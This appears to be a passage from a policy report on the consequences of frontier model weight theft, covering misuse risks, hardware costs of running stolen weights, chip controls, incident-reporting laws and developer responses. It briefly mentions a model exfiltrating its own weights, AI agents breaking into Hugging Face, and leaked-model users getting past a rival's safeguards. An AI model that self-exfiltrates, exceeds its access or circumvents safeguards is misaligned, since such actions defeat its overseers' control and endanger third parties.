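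OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports more about GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier model specialised for security work. The model found two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' programs, which an attacker could have combined. Google fixed one of them, which was high-severity. The model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. OpenAI didn't say how many of these the system's makers had fixed.

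Models for defenders are also attractive to thieves. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5 percent for the general model it was built from. Someone who stole its weights would have few refusals to remove. A thief could also try to steal a defender's login, so OpenAI required individual members of Daybreak to use hardware security keys starting in September.

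### Biological misuse

A software company can copy a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can protect people from a new virus that quickly. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020. Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December, nearly 11 months later, and vaccinating most adults took many more months. This was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, and the scientists knew which virus they had to stop, whereas after a model theft they might not know what the thief was making.

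Publishing a warning about a stolen model is also harder. FireEye could describe its stolen programs because computer owners could then block them. If a developer published the dangerous biological designs its model could produce, it would give them to people who hadn't stolen the model.

Many companies that make DNA to order check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, so they can refuse some thieves' orders. After a theft, the model's developer could privately suggest additions to the list. A thief might then look for a company that doesn't check, or make the DNA himself. Good ventilation, stocks of masks and early detection of outbreaks would help against many diseases, but they take years to build up and work best if they are in place before the theft.

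*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) considers a user who gets the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model the developer still controls. The developer can close the user's account and retrain the model to refuse similar requests. But if the user has already circulated the design widely, it is too late to contain that incident. If the weights are stolen, the developer also can't stop the thief from requesting another design.

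### The hardware a thief needs

A thief needs enough memory to hold the model while it runs. Developers can store each weight with more or fewer bits, and using fewer saves memory at some cost in accuracy. For a model with a trillion weights:

8 bits each: 10¹² × 8 ÷ 8 = 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte

4 bits each: 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 0.5 terabytes

AI companies commonly use servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. The table compares three servers with Nvidia chips. The spare memory holds intermediate results and the text of conversations.

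| Chips in the server | Total memory | Model at 8 bits | Model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, 80 GB each | 640 GB | Needs two servers | Fits, with 140 GB spare |
| Eight H200s, 141 GB each | 1,128 GB | Fits, with 128 GB spare | Fits, with 628 GB spare |
| Eight B200s, 180 GB each | 1,440 GB | Fits, with 440 GB spare | Fits, with 940 GB spare |

One such server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a thief can rent one. At $3 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $576 a day, which a criminal group could afford.

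He could even manage without these chips if he were willing to wait. To produce one token, the computer has to read every weight it uses from memory, so the shortest possible time per token is

size of the weights used ÷ speed of the memory.

Eight H100s together can read about 27 terabytes per second. If the model uses all its weights for every token, reading the 4-bit version takes about 0.019 seconds, so a 1,000-token answer takes at least 19 seconds. An ordinary server with enough memory might read 0.4 terabytes per second, so the same answer would take at least 21 minutes.

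Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion per token, which take up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The ordinary server could read the weights for a 1,000-token answer in about 40 seconds. The calculations would add to that time, but the server would still be fast enough for someone who wants a few answers about making a poison.

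Chips matter more to a thief who wants to run many attacks at once. Suppose an eight-chip server can run 50 automated attacks at the same time. To run 10,000, the thief needs 200 servers, or 1,600 chips. A shortage of chips may prevent a campaign that large, but the thief can keep the weights on a disk until he can get more chips.

### Chip controls and cloud companies

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's shortage of Huawei chips suggests that limited supply can keep a developer from training a leading model, but a limited supply matters less to a developer that has stolen the weights. If the 16,000 chips DeepSeek could get had about as much memory as H100s, they would make 2,000 servers, each able to hold the trillion-weight model at 4 bits. If each server ran 50 attacks at once, together they would run 100,000. A government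 could also take chips from other work to run a stolen model, which a small criminal group can't do. Export controls therefore limit a government that steals a model least, although they may still keep it from running the model as widely as the victim does.

Cloud companies can check who rents their chips. O'Brien and colleagues expected most large-scale AI services to run on these companies' computers, and suggested that the companies could help detect harmful use, trace it to a customer and shut it down. One of their examples is an identity check on new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. This check would miss a thief who runs the model on one server, because he would rent only eight chips. A threshold low enough to include him would also cover a very large number of ordinary customers, and he could still give a false name or use a stolen account.

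In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train certain large models. A thief who only ran a stolen model, without training it further, would not trigger the reporting requirement. The identity check could still help investigators find him after an attack.

### Duties to report a theft

Police, cloud companies and likely targets can act only if they know about a theft. Three sets of rules now require some developers to report thefts, but two apply only after someone has been hurt.

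California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts accessing or removing such a model's weights without authorisation as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

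The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 counted theft of weights as a safety incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers then amended the act to resemble California's law. The new, narrower definition covers unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury, according to a wiki article on the law, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of having good reason to believe so.

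The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to report the removal of model weights even if nobody has been hurt. Its safety chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes the removal as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether it is done by an outsider or by the model itself. A developer must report the breach within five days of learning of it or reasonably suspecting it. The first report must include what the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends the authorities do.

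| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same threshold | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Theft without injury | No report required | No report required | Report required |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
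| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025 |

Suppose a developer covered by all three learns on 10 March 2027 that someone has copied its weights. It has to tell the EU's AI Office by 15 March, but it doesn't have to tell New York or California. On 1 June it discovers that someone has used the stolen model to injure a person. It then has to report the injury to New York by 4 June and to California by 16 June. If the developer never connects the injury with its model, the states may never receive a report.

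Signing the EU code is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that developers who follow the code comply with the AI Act, while others have to show compliance in another way. The Act itself requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

Under the code, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The developer can resolve a theft without recovering the weights, because the code calls for repairing the harm "if possible" and taking measures to reduce the remaining risks.

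California allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). This is a small sum for the largest developers, and a company might fear the publicity more. California keeps the reports out of public records, which should make companies less reluctant to file them. But as a result, a hospital or bank may not learn of the theft unless the developer or the authorities warn it.

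### What courts can reach

A court can punish a thief within its jurisdiction and order companies to stop using what he took. The engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before he left it in 2016, and he later joined Uber. Google's sister company Waymo sued, and in May 2017 a judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from its work on laser sensors. He later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence.

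The order worked because Uber was an American company with a business to protect. It would not have worked on a foreign intelligence service. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies to steal trade secrets, and none is known to have stood trial. Charges can stop the accused from travelling and give governments a basis for sanctions, but they don't stop anyone in another country from running a copied file.

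Under American trade-secret law, a company can be liable for using a secret if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly, so telling other companies about a theft can make them liable if they use the stolen weights. A cloud company that receives clear evidence that a customer is running stolen weights therefore has grounds to close the account under both the law and its own rules. But the developer has to find that customer first. If the weights spread publicly, people who get them later may argue that the weights are no longer secret.

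### Developers' response plans

The leading developers appear to have said little in public about what they would do after a theft of weights. California's law requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they protect unreleased weights and how they respond to critical safety incidents. The law doesn't count a theft as such an incident unless it results in injury, so a developer could meet the incident requirement without saying how it would respond to a theft that injures no one. It may also withhold details to protect its security. Developers may therefore have detailed plans that outsiders can't judge.

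After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused some training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. A developer whose weights were stolen might likewise stop training until it knew how the thief got in, so that the thief couldn't take the next model.

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest list of what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer can block users, limit how often they use the model, restrict its abilities, forbid certain uses or shut it down. The researchers call these measures "deployment corrections" and recommend preparing them in advance, with clear rules about who may order a shutdown at night. But the measures only work if the developer controls access to the model, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer would probably have no control over stolen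 copies. They leave preventing theft to security experts.

One of the paper's imagined cases shows how the same measures could help another company. Someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and users of the leaked copy write requests that get past the safeguards of a competitor's better model. The competitor withdraws its model. It considers keeping the service open for trusted customers but decides against it, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into their accounts. It then gets a copy of the leaked model, uses it to train better defences and restores the service. Its customers have no access until then, while people with the leaked model can go on using it.

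A developer whose weights were stolen could make things worse by shutting down its own copy. The thief would still have the model, but defenders could no longer use it to find the flaws he might exploit. The developer would do better to keep its copy running for defenders, even if it withdraws the model from everyone else.
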